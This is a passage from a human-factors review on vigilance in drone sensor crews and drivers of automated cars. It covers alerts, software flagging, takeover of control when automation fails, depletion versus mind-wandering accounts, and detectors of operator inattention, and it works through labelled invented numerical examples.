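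The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. These students were fully attentive for 64% of the time and distracted for 12%, compared with 34% and 44% in the earlier experiment, so most of them had little need of a reminder. Some found it confusing to be reminded to pay attention when they already were.

One student's attention rose and fell with the chimes. He was the least attentive of the nine, and the researchers suggest that chimes could help people like him, because he scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his score was lower with chimes than without, perhaps because the session with chimes was his first. He beat the average in that session partly because the others did worse when the chimes were on. With nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it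 gives no good reason to install chimes.

A better alert might depend on what the operator is doing. Mackworth's subjects received one telephone call telling them to try harder, and the chimes sounded on a fixed schedule and gave no information. A system with an eye-tracking camera could sound a chime only when the operator had looked away for a minute. Mkrtchyan and colleagues say researchers should test alerts based on the operator's behaviour or the mission's state.

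The Air Force had installed blue ceiling lights for the Reaper squadron to reduce fatigue. More crew members chose blue light alone than any other setting, but in 87% of ratings they judged that it had a neutral effect or none on fatigue. Nobody compared crews' performance with and without it, so they may have chosen it only because it is pleasant to work under. About two-thirds of the crew members relied on caffeine during missions, most often coffee.

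Letting operators act on what they detect may be more promising. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about half an hour, and they detected fewer of them over time. In 2007, Parsons and colleagues let people use a mouse to destroy each threat after detecting it, and the decline disappeared. The action may have made detection more rewarding or the task less dull. A real sensor operator could instead mark each person she sees on a map, which would also leave a record for the next operator.

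### When software looks first

Software that recognises people and vehicles can search the video before the operator does, which changes how many events she has to inspect and how many of them matter. In a hypothetical four-hour watch, 1,000 things move in front of the camera, and ten of them are people leaving a house she is supposed to watch. If the software flags 90% of those people and 5% of the other movements, it produces about 59 alerts, nine of them for people leaving the house.

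| | Operator inspects everything | Operator inspects only alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events to inspect | 1,000 | about 59 |
| Events per hour | 250 | about 15 |
| Critical signals among them | 10 (1%) | 9 (15%) |
| Critical signals she never has to judge | 0 | 1 |

The resource-depletion account predicts that alerts will help the operator, because she makes far fewer judgements and can rest between them. Probability matching also predicts an improvement, because a person who expects 15 signals in every 100 events should be less cautious about reporting them than one who expects a single signal. Each alert also shows her where to look, like the spoken warnings that steadied detection in Edward Hitchcock's air traffic experiment.

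If she correctly confirms 95% of the flagged people, she and the software together catch 86% of all ten, compared with the 73% that the invented operator from earlier detected late in her watch. To catch the person the software missed, she would have to keep watching the 941 movements it did not flag. If she had a 50% chance of noticing that person, this would add half a detection in four hours, on average.

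That is very little reward for her effort, and on the opportunity-cost view her attention will soon go elsewhere. The software does most of the original task, but she must still watch for the figures it misses, which are a tenth as common as the signals she watched for before. Her estimate of an even chance may also be too high, because a figure faint enough to escape the software may be hard for a person to see. The software may also miss an unusual figure, such as somebody hidden under a blanket, who may be the one who matters most.

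Setting the software to flag more readily would reduce its misses but, as with a human observer, would also increase its false alarms. To flag 99% of the people with the same sensitivity, it would have to flag about 27% of everything else as well. It would produce about 281 alerts in four hours, of which 3.5% would be real. The operator would have more alerts to inspect and would have learned that nearly all of them were false.

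In an experiment on how people treat such software over a longer session, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About every two minutes, they received an image in which software had marked suspected enemy tanks, and they had to approve or refuse an attack. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape. Equally often, the students had the much easier task of checking the software's count of green diamonds on a map. They also watched for unknown aircraft, answered messages and checked warning lights.

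The software's advice was right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the others. With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the main dip lasted about half an hour. Accuracy on the diamonds was erratic at first but mostly returned to its starting level in the second hour.

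The decline on the harder task came much later than in most laboratory watches. Having several jobs may have delayed it, because people can recover from one kind of work while doing another. But each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so one mistake changed a student's score for that period by at least 11 percentage points. Some of the ups and downs may also reflect harder images or worse advice at particular moments, since accuracy on the diamonds dipped at the same times in both groups.

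Neither explanation of the decrement accounts neatly for the results. The students rated their workload at 40 out of 100 with the unreliable software and 32 with the reliable software, well below the usual scores for a laboratory watch. If their capacity ran down, the work still didn't feel very demanding to them. They also recovered without a rest. The map showed the drones nearing the end of their routes, and students who knew that they had almost finished may have tried harder, though a depletion theorist could say that they were using a last reserve of capacity.

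On the tank task, the students accepted the software's advice less and less. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting it more often. Ignoring the advice is the opposite of complacency, and it was usually a mistake because the software was right 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that judging the advice took effort, which tired people avoided by ignoring it. Operators may therefore ignore software meant to relieve them when they most need help.

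Every image in that experiment needed an answer, so the students always knew when to look. They never had to search hours of unmarked video for someone the software had missed, which is the harder part of the real job. The Air Force studies did not measure that kind of search either. A test of it would have to show trained crews realistic video with some people left unflagged, hours rather than minutes apart, and record whether the crews noticed them.

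## When automation suddenly hands back control

Software that keeps a drone's camera on a moving car may lose the car under a bridge and return control of the camera to the sensor operator. She may have done little but watch for two hours, and now has a few seconds to find the car again. The load-shift experiments described earlier did not measure how long this kind of takeover takes.

### The steps of a takeover

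The operator has to notice that the software has stopped tracking. She looks at the right part of the display and puts her hand on the camera control. She rebuilds her picture of the situation, including where the car was, how fast it was going and which roads lead away from the bridge. Then she decides where to point the camera and moves it. These steps can overlap. Her hand may reach the control while she is still working out which way the car went.

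Much of the evidence on timing comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on them. An international standard defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some date it from when the driver puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button, while others wait for her first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

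When a study stops timing affects what it can find. Some of the research that Liang and colleagues review suggests that the time people take to put their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. An experimenter who stops timing at that point has measured how long people take to notice and reorient, but may miss a delay in understanding the situation or deciding what to do. Even when people turn the wheel deliberately, they may turn it in the wrong direction.

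### What each explanation predicts

Under either explanation, a loud alarm should solve most of the problem of noticing. It produces what Hemmerich and colleagues call phasic alertness, a quick, brief readiness to respond. This readiness is general, so it prepares the operator to act without indicating where the car is.

According to the depletion account, a long, demanding watch reduces an operator's capacity for judgement, and an alarm gives her no time to restore it. She should be slower to work out what is happening and more likely to choose badly. Nearly everyone who has kept the same watch should be affected to some degree, and longer and harder watches should have a larger effect. If the automation fails without an alarm, nearly everyone should be somewhat less likely to notice.

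The mind-wandering account predicts that an operator's readiness to take over depends on where her attention is when the software fails. If she is following the car, she should take over as quickly as she would have at the start of the watch. If she is planning her weekend, an alarm should bring her attention back promptly, but she will have missed the last minute or so of information and will need to find it before she can decide anything. Without an alarm, she may not notice the failure until her thoughts return to the task by themselves. As the watch goes on, more operators should be distracted at any given moment, but those who are paying attention should respond as quickly as before.

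Neither explanation predicts much trouble with the final movement of the control. Bainbridge argued that operators who have lost their manual skill may move it clumsily, but that skill fades over months or years, not during a watch.

The predictions partly overlap. If people keep some capacity in reserve, they would use it in an emergency, so a depleted operator might perform normally for the few seconds that matter. People may also use up capacity at different rates, which would make performance vary among depleted operators too.

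### Two ways to reach the same average

In an invented example, an attentive operator needs 6 seconds to take over and has 10 seconds before the car is out of reach. The table, whose figures are also invented, divides those seconds among the steps. In one squadron, depletion slows every operator's judgement. In another, 40% of operators are mind-wandering when the alarm sounds and need 6 extra seconds to find out what has happened.

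| Step | Attentive operator | Depleted operator | Mind-wandering operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Reorienting | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Rebuilding the picture | 2.5 s | 4.2 s | 8.5 s |
| Deciding | 1.0 s | 1.7 s | 1.0 s |
| Acting | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Total | 6.0 s | 8.4 s | 12.0 s |

Everyone in the depleted squadron takes 8.4 seconds to take over and keeps track of the car. In the other squadron, 60% of operators take 6 seconds and 40% take 12. Their average is also 8.4 seconds (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 12), but the slower 40% lose track of the car. If the Air Force required an average takeover time of less than 9 seconds, both squadrons would pass.

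Operators' actual times vary more than this. If they varied around these figures with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about 14% of the depleted squadron would run out of time, compared with 37% of the other squadron.

The median, the time that half the operators beat, would mislead a commander even more. With the fixed times in the table, the median is 8.4 seconds in the depleted squadron and 6 seconds in the other, so the other squadron looks faster even though it loses more cars.

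The remedies differ as well. Allowing 13 seconds instead of 10 would give the mind-wandering operators enough time to respond. Allowing only 8 would not change the second squadron's failure rate, but everyone in the depleted squadron would fail. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to see the whole spread of times, especially whether the fastest people have slowed down.

### Failures with and without an alarm

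*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) reports a US Federal Aviation Administration experiment in which 32 people each flew a set route for about 40 minutes from a simulated drone control station. Half had flown ordinary aircraft and the rest had never flown. For some, the software flew the whole route, while the others used a mouse to enter each new heading and altitude. Williams expected the people with more automation to become complacent and respond more slowly when something failed.

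Four failures occurred during the flight, each affecting either the engine or the heading control. The matching number on the display turned red, and the participant had to press a recovery button below it. Half the participants also heard engine noise during the flight and a continuous beep when something failed.

The level of automation had no significant effect on how people responded to engine failures or how well they watched for other aircraft, so the predicted harm from automation did not appear. Sound seemed to matter more. Of the 16 people without sound, four failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds, while all 16 people with sound responded in time. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was 3.3% by Williams's test but about 10% by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, so even this result is uncertain.

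With 16 people at each level of automation, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance. The failures came about once every ten minutes on average, often enough to keep people expecting them. Most importantly, participants only had to press the button under the red number, so they had almost nothing to rebuild or decide, the steps where both explanations predict trouble. Williams suggests that the flight was too short or the task too simple. He adds that Parasuraman and his colleagues had found complacency after only 20 minutes, so the short flight may not be the whole reason.

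Sound may also have changed how the pilots watched. When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted off course before the warning came on. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed the recovery button during the drift, but none of the eight with sound did. Some participants clearly noticed the drift, because they moved the cursor over the button and waited for the warning. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people who trust an alarm may wait for it before acting, which does harm only when the alarm does not cover the failure.

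Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested how well people detect dangers that come without any such warning. Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes and watched the road for the kind of hazards that automation may fail to detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

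Researchers repeated the work in 2019. Drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation could not detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). The decline appeared in both experiments, but largely the same team ran them in the same kind of simulator.

Depletion and mind-wandering can each explain this result. The high workload ratings fit depletion, but boredom could also have raised them. If drivers detect hazards only while attending, mind-wandering could be the sole cause only if the share of time they spent attending fell by 30%, for example from 67% to 47%. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues found a smaller fall over 18 minutes. A 30% fall might be possible over 40 minutes, but only thought probes during the drive could show whether it happened.

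Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues note in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* that people also detect less over time when they drive by hand. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) concluded in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* that the decline is steeper when the car drives itself.

Operators can also miss a silent handback for reasons unrelated to a long watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Because they were distracted, they might have missed the change just as easily in the first five minutes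 of a flight. An alarm they could not overlook would have helped whatever the cause.

### An emergency soon after the handback

In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013) tested what people do in the minutes after they take over. They divided 168 students into three groups. One group sat in a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed, and watched for a symbol that would signal a failure. Another drove by hand through frequent gusts of wind, and the third drove by hand in calm conditions. Half of each group drove for 10 minutes and half for 30.

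Everybody then drove by hand for four minutes on a straight road without wind. The students in the automated car had known that they might have to take over. About two and a half minutes into this last drive, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

| Earlier drive | Average time to brake | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 1.38 s | 0.35 s |
| By hand, calm | 1.22 s | 0.28 s |
| By hand, windy | 1.16 s | 0.30 s |

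At an assumed 60 miles an hour, a car would travel about 4 metres, roughly its own length, in the extra 0.16 seconds measured after the automated drive compared with the calm one. Most students in every group hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car.

Depletion does not easily explain these results. In a first experiment, 108 students rated the windy drive as the most work and the automated drive as the least. If demanding work uses up capacity, the students who had driven in wind should have been slowest to brake, but they were quicker to brake and steer than the students from the automated car. The researchers included Warm and Matthews, who had made the best-known case for depletion five years earlier. This time, the team attributed the slowing to how people manage their effort when a task requires too little of it. A depletion theorist could reply that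 steering in wind and watching for a rare symbol use different pools of capacity.

The results for drive length also give little support to the depletion explanation. Fewer students avoided the van after 30 minutes than after 10, but Saxby and colleagues report that drive length had no effect on how fast people braked or steered. The slowing of reactions may therefore have occurred within the first ten minutes.

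Mind-wandering does not fit the results perfectly either. The students completed questionnaires before and after the drive, and their worry scores, which included thoughts unrelated to the task, fell slightly in all three groups. But those scores also included self-consciousness, low self-esteem and thoughts about the task, so they could hide a rise in daydreaming. In the automated car, the score that fell most was engagement, a mixture of energy, interest and concentration.

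The published times cannot show whether automation slowed all drivers or only some. Suppose it slowed 37% of drivers by 0.44 seconds and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise from 1.22 to 1.38 seconds and the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.35, matching the table. But a smaller delay for every driver, varying slightly from one to another, would produce the same figures. The difference in standard deviation may also be due to chance.

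Saxby and colleagues also left drivers who did not respond out of their averages. Eleven drivers never braked and 22 never steered. Some of them may have used the other control instead, but the averages would also have excluded any driver who did nothing because her thoughts were elsewhere.

The students' driving before the emergency gave no sign of the danger. Their lane position was least steady in the first 30 seconds of the last drive, when those from the automated car were regaining control of the steering. After that, the automated group kept a steadier line than the group that had driven through wind. A supervisor who watched a drone pilot fly smoothly for two minutes after a handback could wrongly conclude that the pilot was ready for an emergency.

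### An out-of-date picture

Mind-wandering is likely to do the most harm to an operator's awareness of the situation. Researchers commonly divide this awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Automation researchers describe an operator who has lost one or more of these levels as "out of the loop". Gouraud and colleagues argue in their 2017 review that mind-wandering can cause this state.

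They draw on a theory in which inattention leads to more inattention. An operator whose mind wanders misses a small event, such as the car changing lanes, so her picture of the situation becomes slightly wrong. The display then makes less sense to her and holds her attention less well, so she misses more. On this view, the delay at a handback should depend on how long her mind has been wandering as well as whether it is wandering at that moment. The invented example gave every mind-wandering operator the same 6-second delay, but someone who drifted off ten seconds ago should lose much less time than someone who did so ten minutes ago.

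Automation seems to encourage mind-wandering. Casner and Schooler used thought probes with pilots flying simulated landing approaches. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not need to interact with the system. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but tended to think about other things.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that trust in the software is part of the cause. A person who believes that an autopilot will not fail devotes less mental capacity to it, which leaves more for unrelated thoughts. If so, a more reliable autopilot should produce more mind-wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) reports a later experiment in which the same three researchers had 16 people supervise an obstacle-avoiding autopilot for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. They found that the frequency of mind-wandering did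 not depend on reliability. With 16 people, they could have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a bored operator trusts the automation.

The evidence that mind wandering then slows a takeover is much weaker. In a NASA database of aviation incidents, analysts found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that suggested over-reliance on automation. But those reports come from people explaining afterwards what went wrong, and a failure of vigilance could mean depleted attention, mind wandering or a glance in the wrong direction. In laboratory experiments, people responded more slowly and less accurately when automation had been in control instead of them. This could be because their picture of the situation was out of date, but it doesn't show that unrelated thoughts were the cause. Gouraud and colleagues accept that the link remains unclear.

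Researchers could test the mind-wandering and depletion accounts directly by stopping the simulation at the handback, blanking the displays and asking the operator where the car was and what it was doing. They already use this method, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, to measure what pilots know. If they first asked each operator what she had been thinking about, they could see whether those who were daydreaming knew the least about the car. If the mind-wandering account is right, the others should know as much as they would have early in the watch. If nearly all the operators knew somewhat less than that, depletion would look more likely.

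### Takeover times and other activities

Liang and colleagues found that takeover times vary. In one analysis of 520 cases from published studies, average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues also report that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

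Takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of drivers who need much more time than average. A car that allows only the average time will therefore hand control to some people who are not ready. Mind-wandering would produce a tail like this, as in the invented squadron, but reaction times are usually skewed even when people are paying attention, and age, traffic and the type of warning also affect them. Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time, so the tail alone is poor evidence for any one of them.

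Many drivers in these experiments were also doing something else. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues explain in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* that a driver in a conditionally automated car may turn to other activities and has to intervene only when the car signals. The driver can therefore stop watching altogether, so a slow takeover does not necessarily involve a vigilance decrement. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) reports that other activities generally lengthen takeovers. Liang and colleagues report the same effect, especially for mentally demanding activities.

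A driver reading messages and a daydreaming operator both lack recent information. But the driver also needs time to look up from her phone and perhaps free her hands, whereas the operator may already be looking at the display. Results from distracted drivers therefore probably overstate how long a daydreaming operator takes to reorient, and they cannot show the effect of time on task alone.

To separate the effects of time on task and distraction, an experimenter could hand back control after either 10 or 60 minutes, with half the drivers at each time watching the road and half reading. Time on task would explain slower takeovers at 60 minutes than at 10 among drivers who only watched, and distraction would explain slower takeovers by readers than by watchers at 10 minutes. Saxby and colleagues came closest to the watching half of this design, using drives of different lengths and no phones,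 but their emergency came after control had already returned to the drivers.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) reports that drivers given less warning made their first response sooner, but then handled the car more violently and took longer to get it fully under control. They had acted before they knew what the traffic around them was doing. A fast first response may therefore mean that the driver has not reassessed the situation, so reaction time alone does not show the full effect of a shorter warning.

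More recent work has the same difficulty. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) describes an experiment in which drivers watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages, until a warning came five seconds before the critical event. The researchers chose five seconds because earlier studies had found it long enough for drivers to begin a response. They measured how long drivers took to press a button marked "takeover". The mind-wandering operator in the invented example would easily pass such a test, because she notices the alarm and has her hand on the control after 1.5 seconds, but she then needs another 10.5 seconds to do anything useful.

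### From drivers to sensor crews

A driver who has not been paying attention can work out much of what is happening by looking through the windscreen, because the road and the traffic are in front of her. When a drone's software loses track of a car, the car may no longer be on the screen. The sensor operator then has to work out where it went from memory, and if her mind was wandering, she will remember little. Mind-wandering before a handback is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for her than for a driver.

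She may also have less time than drivers' averages suggest. If the camera's picture covers 200 metres of ground and a car in the centre travels at 30 miles an hour, the car leaves the picture after about 7.5 seconds. The attentive operator in the invented example would catch it in 6 seconds. The depleted operator, at 8.4 seconds, would just miss it but could probably find it by widening the view. After 12 seconds, the car could be 160 metres away in any direction the roads allow. In open country, the area to search would be four times as large as after 6 seconds.

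Nobody knows how well results from students in 40-minute drives apply to trained crews after several hours of work. Cabrall found major differences in instructions and surroundings even between simulator and on-road driving experiments. In one respect, simulators may suit drone crews better than they suit drivers. A drone crew, like a volunteer in a simulator, is in no physical danger, while a driver on a real motorway knows that a mistake could kill her. But the crew know that other people may die, which the volunteer does not have to consider.

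Unlike a lone driver, a sensor operator has crewmates. The pilot or an intelligence analyst may have been watching the tracked car when she was not, and can tell her where it went. If two people's minds each wander 40% of the time, independently of each other, both will be inattentive 16% of the time. The figure will be higher if a quiet night makes both lose focus at once. A handback procedure could require a crew member who was paying attention to call out the car's last position and direction.

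*Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* describes proposals for remote operators to monitor a group of self-driving vehicles and take control of one in snow or in an emergency. There could be more vehicles than operators, because the vehicles would seldom all need help at once. But when a vehicle did need help, its operator would often have been looking at another. Even if she had worked diligently for the whole watch, what she knew about the vehicle needing help would be out of date, so nearly everybody in the invented example might need 12 seconds.

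### Earlier alerts

One way to help a slow operator is to warn her sooner. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers who have more time respond later but control the car better and have fewer accidents. The benefit stops growing when the warning comes very early, and drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers therefore propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a margin.

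A staged alert applies the same idea without a prediction. The software would first warn the operator that it might lose track of the car it is following, for example because the car is approaching a bridge, and would issue a takeover request only if it did lose track. In the invented example, a warning 4 seconds before the takeover request would give the mind-wandering operator 14 seconds instead of 10, which would be enough for her to succeed. A depleted operator would also have more time, but might still make a poor decision.

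The experiments on alerts support this only indirectly. Sound may have helped Williams's participants respond in time, and reliable spoken warnings kept detection steady in Edward Hitchcock's air traffic experiment, but neither experiment tested a two-stage warning. The early alert would also often be wrong, since most cars that go under a bridge come out again. Suppose the software loses its car once in a four-hour watch, gives an early alert before 90% of such losses, and gives one needless alert an hour. Only 0.9 of every 4.9 early alerts, or 18%, would then be followed by a handback, and an operator would soon learn to take the alerts less seriously.

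The alert's content may matter more than its timing. A display that replayed the last ten seconds before the software lost the car would show a daydreaming operator what she had missed. If the replay ran at double speed and cut the time she needed to understand the scene from 8.5 seconds to 6, she would take over in 9.5 seconds, just in time to keep the car. An operator who had followed the car throughout would need a way to skip the replay.

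### Monitoring the operator's state

If software could tell when an operator's mind was wandering, it could warn her earlier or ask a colleague to watch. Gouraud and colleagues reviewed attempts to detect wandering from physical signs, mostly while people were reading. They give the results as kappa, which measures how far a detector improves on chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

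A kappa of 0 means a detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is perfect. One detector based on sweating and one based on heart rate each reached 0.22, and one based on eye movements reached 0.31. The best detector reached 0.33 using brain signals recorded while people attended to or ignored sensations of movement.

These figures are low for a safety system. Suppose an operator's mind wanders 40% of the time, and an eye-movement detector with a kappa of 0.31 also flags mind-wandering 40% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the detector would be right about 67% of the time. It would catch 59% of the moments when her mind was wandering and wrongly flag 28% of the moments when she was attending.

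Sleepiness detectors can do better. One that measured blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light identified drowsiness with about 84% success. But an operator can be wide awake and thinking about her holiday, and a detector that measures only sleepiness would class her as ready.

Sensor operators are easier to monitor than drivers or pilots because they sit still in steady light, and an eye-tracking camera can monitor them without contact. Heart rate and sweating are less promising measures because stress, movement and temperature also affect them. Reaction times work well in the laboratory but are of little use when an operator has nothing to react to for an hour. People also differ so much that a detector may need separate settings for each operator.

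*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task* (2026) links task disengagement and declining vigilance to different patterns of eye movement. If other researchers can replicate the result with working crews, a camera might show which problem an operator has. A supervisor could then send her for a rest if her vigilance was declining, or give her something to do if she had only disengaged.

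Until then, the number of false flags should limit how anyone uses such a detector. A chime at every flag would interrupt an attentive operator more than a quarter of the time. Software could instead use the flags silently to decide how early to announce a possible handback or whether to alert the pilot as well. A false flag would then distract the crew for a few seconds.
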